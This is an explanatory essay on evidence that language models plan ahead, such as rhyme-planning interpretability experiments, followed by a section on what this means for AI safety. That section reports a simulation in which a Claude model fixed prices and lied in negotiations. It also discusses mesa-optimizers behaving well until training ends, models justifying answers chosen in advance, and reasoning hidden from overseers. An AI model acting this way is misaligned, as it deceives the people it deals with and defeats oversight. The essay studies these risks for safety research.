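In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first line of a rhyming couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written this line word by word and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Or it could have thought of "rabbit" first and written toward it. The experiment, which Maar and colleagues recount, went as follows:

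1. Lindsey and colleagues used an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to translate the model's activations into features. A feature is a number that should be high only when one particular concept is present, and most features are zero on any given text.
2. They examined the newline, the token that ends the first line. Features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active there, before the model had written any of the second line.
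3. They suppressed the "rabbit" features. The model then chose other rhymes much more often and wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".
4. They added features for a word that didn't fit, such as "green". The model could then end its line with that word instead of a rhyme.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that the added word appeared in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, and that the same changes had no effect at any other token.

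The third step is the most informative because the middle of the line changed along with its last word. "Like a starving" leads to an animal, while "a powerful" suits a habit. The model represented a future word and used it to choose the words before it, which is look-ahead. It is less clear whether the model also planned, in the sense of predicting the line each candidate rhyme would produce and choosing the better one. It represented more than one rhyme, but the experiment doesn't show that it predicted or compared the resulting lines.

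Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the company hasn't released the model's weights, so later researchers studied open models instead.

### How planning changes with size

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define latent planning by two conditions on a model's representation of a later word. The representation must cause the model to write that word (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to it (backward planning). For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later write "Austin" because of that representation. But it would write "is" in between whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning.

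In one test, five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant". All five models did well when the right article was "a", which is more common. The two smallest never wrote "an", and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

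The smaller models could often work out the answer but still failed to make the words before it agree with it. In a similar task about animals leaving a group, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned word. Switching off those for "accountant" made "an" less likely. In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, while boosting random features didn't help. A language model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would not involve planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same method worked for "there is 1 dog", where that explanation is much less plausible.

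Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The largest model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. The larger models still did some forward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with features for another sound, these models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases.

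To look for backward planning, the researchers deleted the last word of each line written under this intervention and had the model fill it in again. If the model had written toward the new rhyme, these lines should have made that rhyme easier to reach. But with the intervention still on, the model reached it about as often from its original line as from these. With the intervention off, it went back to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. In a few cases, larger models prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but seldom a whole line.

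Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage models to plan backward. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", the text continues with "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Training a model on text it generates might encourage more planning.

### A broader claim from a simpler method

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that all of them plan implicitly. They used a steering vector instead of a transcoder. For each model, they averaged the activations at the end of lines rhyming with one word, such as "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with another, such as "sick", and multiplied the difference by 1.5. When they added this vector at a single token, the model usually produced the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed at all.

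Steering a model toward a different rhyme also changed some of the words leading up to it. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left, with no sign that a rhyme was required. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance. The steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one. On questions with one-noun answers, steering also changed the article before the noun in all 23 models.

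The tests differ in ways that may explain why these results seem to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's findings on couplets. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view, so the model could use it to produce the required rhyme even if the second line hadn't led up to it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line can help, and a small effect is easier to detect. But their test can't show how early the plan began. "Bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely ending even if the plan for "light" formed only when the model wrote "bathed". The evidence is consistent with short plans in many models and much rarer plans for a whole line. Both groups found that planning gets stronger with model size.

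### Information a model has and information it uses

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied where in the text language models store a rhyme plan. For 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights, they asked separately whether a probe can read the coming rhyme from the activations at a token and whether changing those activations changes the rhyme.

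At the newline in a couplet, probes could read the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, and the signal generally grew with model size. The rhyme was about eight tokens away on average. At that distance in ordinary text, probes predicted tokens no better than guessing from token frequency, so the models were treating couplets differently from ordinary text.

Ma and Rui then copied activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In one case, the first line ended in "fright". When they replaced the activations for that word with those for "fear", the model continued "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that used the other couplet's rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one token in every layer.

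| Model | At the rhyme word | At the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the rhyme word lost its influence around layer 30 of 62, just as the newline gained it. The newline's effect peaked at 63%, and five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the newline could account for about 90% of that effect. The experiment used only five pairs of couplets, so the true peak could plausibly be from 48% to 78%, but the zeros and near-zeros for the other models are hard to explain by chance.

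The high figures for the rhyme word are weaker evidence of planning than they look. In the early layers, the activations at "fright" mostly represent the word itself, so replacing them is nearly the same as editing the poem. A model that chose a rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond in the same way. This also weakens the evidence from Maar and colleagues' steering results, which were usually strongest at the last word of the first line, in lower layers. The newline, by contrast, has no sound of its own, so a rhyme stored there is one the model has already computed from the first line.

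The two studies' results at the newline are consistent. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2. Model size can't fully explain the effect, since it appears in a model with 9 billion weights but not in one with 70 billion.

Jacopin gave two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, four-line poems missing only the last word, then suppressed the features for the natural rhyme and added a feature for a different word. In one poem, this raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%, but only when Jacopin made the change at the last token of the prompt. The first version of the paper mistakenly presented this as a replication of the Claude result. A correction in July 2026 explained that later experiments had found no effect at the newline in these models.

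Intervening at the last token before the rhyme changes the word the model is about to produce, so it doesn't show look-ahead. Jacopin also failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B with steering vectors, although this method worked in all the models that Maar and colleagues tested. The two experiments used different prompts, but nobody has yet shown which difference between them explains the different results.

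### Is the information a by-product?

Researchers can read later words from a model's activations, perhaps only because the information that helps predict the next word also helps predict the words after it. Hanna and Ameisen give the extreme case of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, although the model has no need to plan.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) uses the term "breadcrumbs" for computations that help a model predict the next token and happen to help with later ones too. In "pre-caching", by contrast, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with a later one. Training can encourage pre-caching because later predictions draw on earlier activations. An error at the tenth token of a text, for example, can adjust what the model computes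 at the third. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so the model learned at each position only to predict the next token. If breadcrumbs are enough, this "myopic" model should do nearly as well as an ordinary one.

The first task rewards preparation. The model reads a list of random numbers, and at each position it has to either repeat the current number or add up a complicated function of each of the previous ten. Computing the function as each number arrives doesn't help at that position, but it leaves far less to do later. The errors show that the ordinary model had learned to prepare. When the sum was due at 30% of positions, its error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

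The results on natural text were very different. GPT-2, a small model, had a prediction loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the improvement that comes from seeing earlier text (1.93 of 2.05 points), so breadcrumbs explain most of this model's benefit from context. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

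Planning that matters at only a few tokens can be hard to detect in the average loss over all tokens. If a plan lowered the loss by 2 points at one token in a hundred, such as the last token in a line of verse, the average would fall by only 0.02.

Myopic training also doesn't rule out every kind of planning. Representing "accountant" in advance helps a model predict "an" as the next word, so it could learn to do this without any reward for preparing later words. A better test in such cases is to change the representation of the later word. If the earlier word changes too, the representation affects which earlier word the model produces, however the model came to have it.

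The by-product explanation is hardest to rule out for longer stretches of text. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the break between two paragraphs contain information about the next paragraph. They inserted these activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt and had it generate text. They also trained a simple map from the activations to a numerical summary of the coming paragraph, and used another network to turn that summary into text.

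Each result's score is its similarity to the real next paragraph, where 1 is a perfect match. A blank prompt scored 0.20, the transplanted activations 0.43 and the trained map 0.55. Showing the blank model the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the activations held about as much information about the paragraph as those five tokens. With the whole preceding text, the model scored 0.82.

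Pochinkov and colleagues found much less information about the outline of a whole document. In Gemma-2-9B, little information about the next topic was available before the paragraph break. Similarity to the coming paragraph was 0.12 just before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. This suggests that the model starts working on the next paragraph when it reaches it, rather than preparing for it while finishing the last one.

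Counting readable information as planning is too generous. A model that is about to start a paragraph on Mayan architecture needs the topic to choose the first word, so the topic would be present even if the model did no planning. The transplant shows that a model can use this information when it has no other information available, but not that it relies on it in normal writing, when the earlier text is also there.

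*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) found that how far ahead a model's activations are informative depends on the task. In path-finding problems they carried information well beyond the next token, while in an artificial grammar most of it concerned the next token. The models also kept information about correct answers they didn't give. A planner that compares several candidates would be expected to do this, but the evidence is statistical. To test whether the unused answers affect the model's choice, an experiment would have to alter one of them and see whether the choice changed.

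| Task and model | Main evidence | Is a by-product ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of earlier numbers, small models built for the task | Myopic training ruins performance | Yes |
| "A" or "an", "is" or "are", Qwen-3 with 4 to 14 billion weights | Changing the later word's features changes the earlier word | Yes, over a very short distance |
| Couplets, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Changing the planned rhyme changes the words before it | Yes, where planned words were detectable |
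| Couplets, Gemma-3-27B | Changing the newline changes the rhyme | Yes, for the rhyme itself |
| Couplets, largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models | The newline holds the rhyme, but changing it has almost no effect | No |
| Next paragraph, Llama-3.2-3B | The topic is readable | No |
| Ordinary text, GPT-2 | Myopic training does little harm | No, and it explains most of the benefit of context |

### Plans written out as text

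Maar and colleagues cite an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that a system that takes constant time per token can't do principled reasoning by itself. The argument has some force for a single pass. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and there are no shortcuts. If each of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers can do one step, a single pass can't finish the problem. But if the model writes down its intermediate results, the next pass can start from them, and its total computing time grows with the length of the text.

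Written reasoning should therefore help most with long chains of dependent steps, and least with facts that a model can recall in one pass. The gain also depends on what other information the model has. In ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, maximum reasoning effort raised the score far more when the model kept only its notes between requests than when it also kept its earlier reasoning.

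Writing more tokens gives a model more passes in which to compute, so even a large gain wouldn't show that the content of the text is responsible. Wu and colleagues found signs that models can use filler tokens, which carry no information, to do part of the calculation in a multiplication task. A fair comparison should include the same model writing the same amount of meaningless text. If that helps as much as real reasoning does, the gain comes from the extra computation rather than the plan.

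Language models sometimes choose an answer before they write out their reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models nudged toward wrong answers often wrote explanations justifying them. Maar and colleagues, who cite a similar finding by Chen and colleagues (2025) in newer reasoning models, interpret this as implicit planning on a larger scale. On this interpretation, text that looks like a plan is partly the result of an earlier one. The model settles on the suggested answer in its activations and then writes an argument that leads up to it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line that led up to "rabbit".

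This interpretation is plausible, but reasoning prompted by a hint can still affect the answer. Suppose a model answers A without a hint and B when a hint points to B. An experimenter could remove the hint, keep the reasoning the model wrote with it, and ask for the answer again. If the model still answers B, the text alone is enough to produce the effect. If it returns to A, the hint must have acted mostly through the activations. Putting the reasoning written without the hint after the hinted question would test whether the hint can change the answer without changing the text. The results may well differ between tasks, since a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question before it writes anything, but not the result of a long calculation that it can't finish in one pass.

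If a higher level has to be a separate part of the system, then written reasoning is the same policy running for longer, because the same weights produce both the plan and the answer. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, whose search an experimenter can remove, the language model has no separate planner.

A hierarchy can use the same machinery at every level. Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS used one search procedure throughout, and its higher levels differed only in leaving out details. A language model does something similar if it first writes "take the subway to the bridge, then walk" and then works out each leg. The written line narrows what the model considers next. It acts as a higher level to the extent that the later text follows it, which an experimenter can test by deleting or changing the line. To have planned in the full sense, the model must also have compared the subway with another option, either in the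 text or in its activations. Writing more doesn't guarantee this, since a model can write a thousand words about the first route it thinks of.

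## What the answer changes for AI safety

If a language model follows the plan it has written, a safety researcher can learn what it is likely to do by reading the plan. If training fixed the behaviour beforehand, the training data may reveal more. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, ask where optimization happens because the answer suggests where to look for a system's goals. It also affects how they expect the system to act in situations that never came up in training. ("Level" here means a rank in a control hierarchy, except in comparisons between training and acting, which concern timescales.)

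"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a simple example of how a new situation can expose the wrong goal. An agent earns a reward for reaching the door in each of many mazes, and every door happens to be red, so "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward. If the agent is then put in a maze with a blue door and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the door or skilfully find its way to a red object. We can't predict which from its training record.

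A system can learn the wrong rule without planning anything. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions a program for sorting pictures of cats and dogs that learns to label white animals as dogs, because this worked on its training pictures. Researchers worry most about a wrong goal combined with a capable planner, because planning can let a system pursue that goal in unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent that searches for routes can reach the wrong object through a maze unlike any in its training, while an agent that had only memorized turns would probably get lost.

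### A helper that cares about stairs

*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) addresses one version of this problem, which is how to build an agent out of parts that don't work against one another. Suppose an agent that builds houses creates a helper to design the stairs. A helper that cared only about stairs might design a magnificent staircase that leaves no room for a kitchen. The helper should care about stairs only as part of a house. But if it weighed everything that makes a house good, it would be a second house-building agent, and the first would have saved no work by creating it.

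Demski and Garrabrant trace conflicts between parts to subgoals, pointers and search. The trouble with the stairs comes from subgoals. Dividing a task may be the only efficient way to do it, but each part then has a narrower aim than the whole.

A pointer lets a part refer to the main goal without containing it. The stair-builder can't store everything that makes a house good, so it might aim for the main agent's approval of its drawings. A drawing that hides a flaw may then earn the same approval as one without flaws. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people or programs optimize for it.

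Search can create conflicts that nobody designed. Programmers find it easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write the translation system. If the problem is rich enough and the search powerful enough, the result may be a mesa-optimizer, a system that itself searches for outputs that score high on its own objective. The programmers never specified this objective, and it only has to produce good results in training. For example, a search for a pizza-maker might find a system whose objective is to knead dough. Demski and Garrabrant expect such objectives to resemble useful rules of thumb, because a mesa-optimizer that repeated the whole original search would be pointless.

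Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is a whole trained network that runs an optimization process. The term doesn't imply a small agent hidden inside the network, so it isn't another name for the stair-building helper.

One remedy is to search for ways to make stairs without building anything whose goal is to make stairs. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is enough, because a powerful search may still find something that pursues goals. In the worst case, such a mesa-optimizer would detect that it was in training and behave well until training ended.

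Testing alone can't rule this out. Suppose we want a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 would be a disaster. We can't understand its code, so we run it and wait. Some programs of the same length eventually print a 0, and we can't be certain ours is safe until it has run for longer than the slowest of them takes to do so. This waiting time grows faster with the length of the program than any computable function. Real computers have limited memory, which makes the wait finite and computable but hardly helps. A program with 100 bits of memory could print about 10³⁰ 1s before its first 0. Few trained systems are likely to be this bad, but the argument is a good reason to look inside a system as well as test it.

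### Short deadlines and narrow outputs

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought *Subsystem Alignment* assumed that every helper has long-term goals. When he writes a blog post, he tries to write a good one without considering how it serves his other goals, yet he doesn't recheck every word. He suggested that his goal may include a time limit, or that an unusual strategy would make him stop and consult his wider goals. A subgoal could similarly come with a deadline, a restricted set of actions, or a requirement to use normal methods. For example, a stair-builder that has ten minutes to choose among twenty standard staircases, and can't alter the floor plan, has little opportunity to damage the rest of the house.

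Shah's reply works well for helpers that someone sets up deliberately, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that those might not be very hard to align. The reply is weaker for a system that emerges from training, because nobody sets that system's deadlines. Training might produce sensible limits, as evolution and experience apparently did in Shah, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist, who builds machine-learning models at work, argued that many parts can't do much harm because their outputs are narrow. One of these models only selects which items to show a user, and even a superhuman intelligence in its place could do little damage if it had no other output. With ten items, there are 1,024 possible selections. If all of them are equally likely by default, the model can contribute at most 10 bits per selection, however well it searches. But what the output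 controls matters more than the number of bits, since a single bit can decide whether a traveller catches her train.

David Manheim answered that even an unintelligent part will have the wrong goal if its designers can't give it the full objective. Elsewhere in the discussion, he imagined a self-driving car that doesn't know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour usually injures or kills. A part whose only goal was accurate knowledge would favour finding out by experiment. Manheim is right that a simple part can have a bad goal, but this doesn't refute nostalgebraist, because the part can't run the experiment if it can only report estimates and has no influence over the steering.

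The narrow-output reply applies to fewer systems today than it did in 2018. Anthropic's *persona selection model* essay (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's language models, ran a business with instructions to maximize profits. The model colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Nostalgebraist's argument doesn't cover a system that can send any message, because its output is far too broad.

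### Whether learned answers are safer

Beren Millidge thinks that safety also depends on whether a system uses direct optimization, working out its answers when a case arises, or amortized optimization, relying on answers it learned in advance. Millidge argues that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can act in ways that have nothing in common with its past behaviour, because a deeper search can find plans that a shallower one missed. An amortized system estimates which answers are likely given its training data. If harmful answers are very rare in the data, more computing power should make these estimates more accurate and the system therefore safer. The main danger is that the system generalizes badly and gives a harmful answer more probability than the data justify.

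Staying near the data also limits what the system can do. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training data contains no such textbook, only people's guesses about what such a book might contain, so a better model would just produce more realistic guesses.

Millidge argues that developers of amortized systems can choose the training data as well as the reward, whereas with an unlimited direct optimizer everything depends on getting the reward right. Millidge also thinks sudden jumps in ability are less likely in amortized systems, and expects their behaviour in new situations to be predictable from how their performance improves with size.

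A reader questioned this last claim because researchers can measure how errors fall on familiar kinds of data but can't list every kind of unfamiliar situation, so we can't infer from the trend how fast errors fall there. This objection seems right, and it matters because the dispute is about unfamiliar situations. Another reader pointed out that an agent learning from rewards collects its own data. If it happens to find a harmful method that earns a reward, it learns that method too. Finding and removing all such methods from its experience could be as hard as keeping a direct optimizer from finding them.

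Even if amortized systems are safer, developers may go on to build other kinds. One critic of Millidge's essay expected them to learn to build more direct optimizers, for the same reasons that they want powerful AI at all. Developers can also add search to an amortized system, as AutoGPT did by having a language model work toward a goal over many steps. The safety argument then applies only to the learned part, and the combined system can still find a plan that the learned part would never have proposed as its first answer.

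### What reasoning models change

Millidge doubted mesa-optimizers because the networks of 2022 could do little search in a single pass. But he allowed that an optimizer could form across several passes if the output of one carried information to the next. He thought this would probably be hard to develop through ordinary text prediction, but noted that models are given scratchpads almost entirely to carry information forward.

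Reasoning models have such a scratchpad. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits them with a large improvement in language models since the end of 2024. Developers train them with extensive reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the models do better when they use more computation before answering. Since such a model can spread its work over thousands of passes, the limit on how much it can compute in one pass is no longer a good reason to think a language model can't optimize directly.

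There is also less reason to expect reasoning models to stay near their training data. A model that only imitates text has some tendency to stay close to what people wrote, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, which can include methods that appear nowhere in that text. Reasoning models are still partly amortized, since training also teaches them which steps to try, but they might find harmful methods that weren't in their original data.

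On the other hand, some of the search now happens in words that people can read, which makes it easier to inspect than a search inside the network. This only helps if the text shows how the model reached its answer, and models sometimes write a justification for an answer they have already chosen. Millidge also warned that a model could hide information in its output for later passes to use. Anthropic discusses a related worry, that training could turn the written reasoning into a language that helps the model but that people can't understand.

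*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers some evidence that reasoning models aren't very consistent optimizers. It measures how much of a model's error comes from variance, meaning that the model fails differently on different attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error is variance. In every task and leading model the paper measured, the share of error due to variance grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting. In several settings, it was also greater in larger models.

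The paper concludes that future AI systems may sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That is a reasonable inference from how these models fail, but the evidence about how they succeed is weaker. A planner with a poor model of the world would also fail in a different way each time, even if its goal never changed.

### Where each view would look

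Suppose an AI system that designs houses starts adding staircases nobody asked for. A researcher who thinks planning does most of the optimizing would look for the planner's objective, check whether extra stairs raise a design's score, and then change the objective to see whether the designs change. This may be difficult in a trained network, which may not store its objective in one place. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent goal, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. If the planning view is wrong, the researcher may find a harmless objective and miss a habit that produces the stairs. The planner may not even control the design, as the chess network's forgotten puzzles show.

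If learning did the optimizing beforehand, a researcher would look at the training process. Perhaps the people who rated designs preferred impressive staircases, or most of the example houses had two floors. The researcher could change the ratings or the examples and retrain the system. But the same training record can fit several goals, as it did when every door was red. *Institutional AI* (2026) warns that safety measures built around the training objective don't necessarily carry over to an objective the trained system has developed. A researcher who checked only the data and rewards could miss a mesa-optimizer.

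A researcher who believes that intelligence comes from simple parts would examine how the parts interact. For example, one part might add stairs wherever two floors lack a connection, while another keeps removing that connection to widen a hallway. Neither part has a goal that involves extra staircases, so inspecting each one alone would reveal nothing wrong. The researcher would instead change a rule or a connection between parts. But this would probably fail if a planner had the goal of adding stairs. If one way of adding them were blocked, the planner would look for another, and the researcher would keep treating each new staircase as a separate fault.

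The view that every level optimizes creates the most work for researchers, who have to find out what each part aims at and whether those aims conflict. They also have to check what happens when one part gets stronger. For example, some image generators are trained by making two networks compete, and training can fail if one becomes so good that the other no longer gets a useful signal. Demski and Garrabrant therefore recommend designs that don't depend on the parts being equally powerful. But if most parts have no goals worth finding, researchers may spend months on unimportant components and have too little time left to study the planner.

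Anthropic asks a similar question about the "Assistant", the character that a language model plays when it talks to users. On one view, all of the model's goal-directed behaviour comes from this character, and the network is like an operating system that runs it. On the opposite view, the network has alien goals of its own and is only playing the Assistant. On an intermediate view, the network may have some limited goals that affect which character it plays.

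If the system's goals come from the character, researchers can look for traits such as deceptiveness in the network's activations, and developers can add stories about well-behaved AI systems to the training data. If the network has separate goals, researchers could inspect the character thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and still fail to predict what the system would do. Anthropic is confident that the character explains an important part of current models' behaviour, but not that it explains all of it. *The persona selection model* also leaves open how more reinforcement learning will affect how much the character explains, and how anyone would detect goals emerging outside it.
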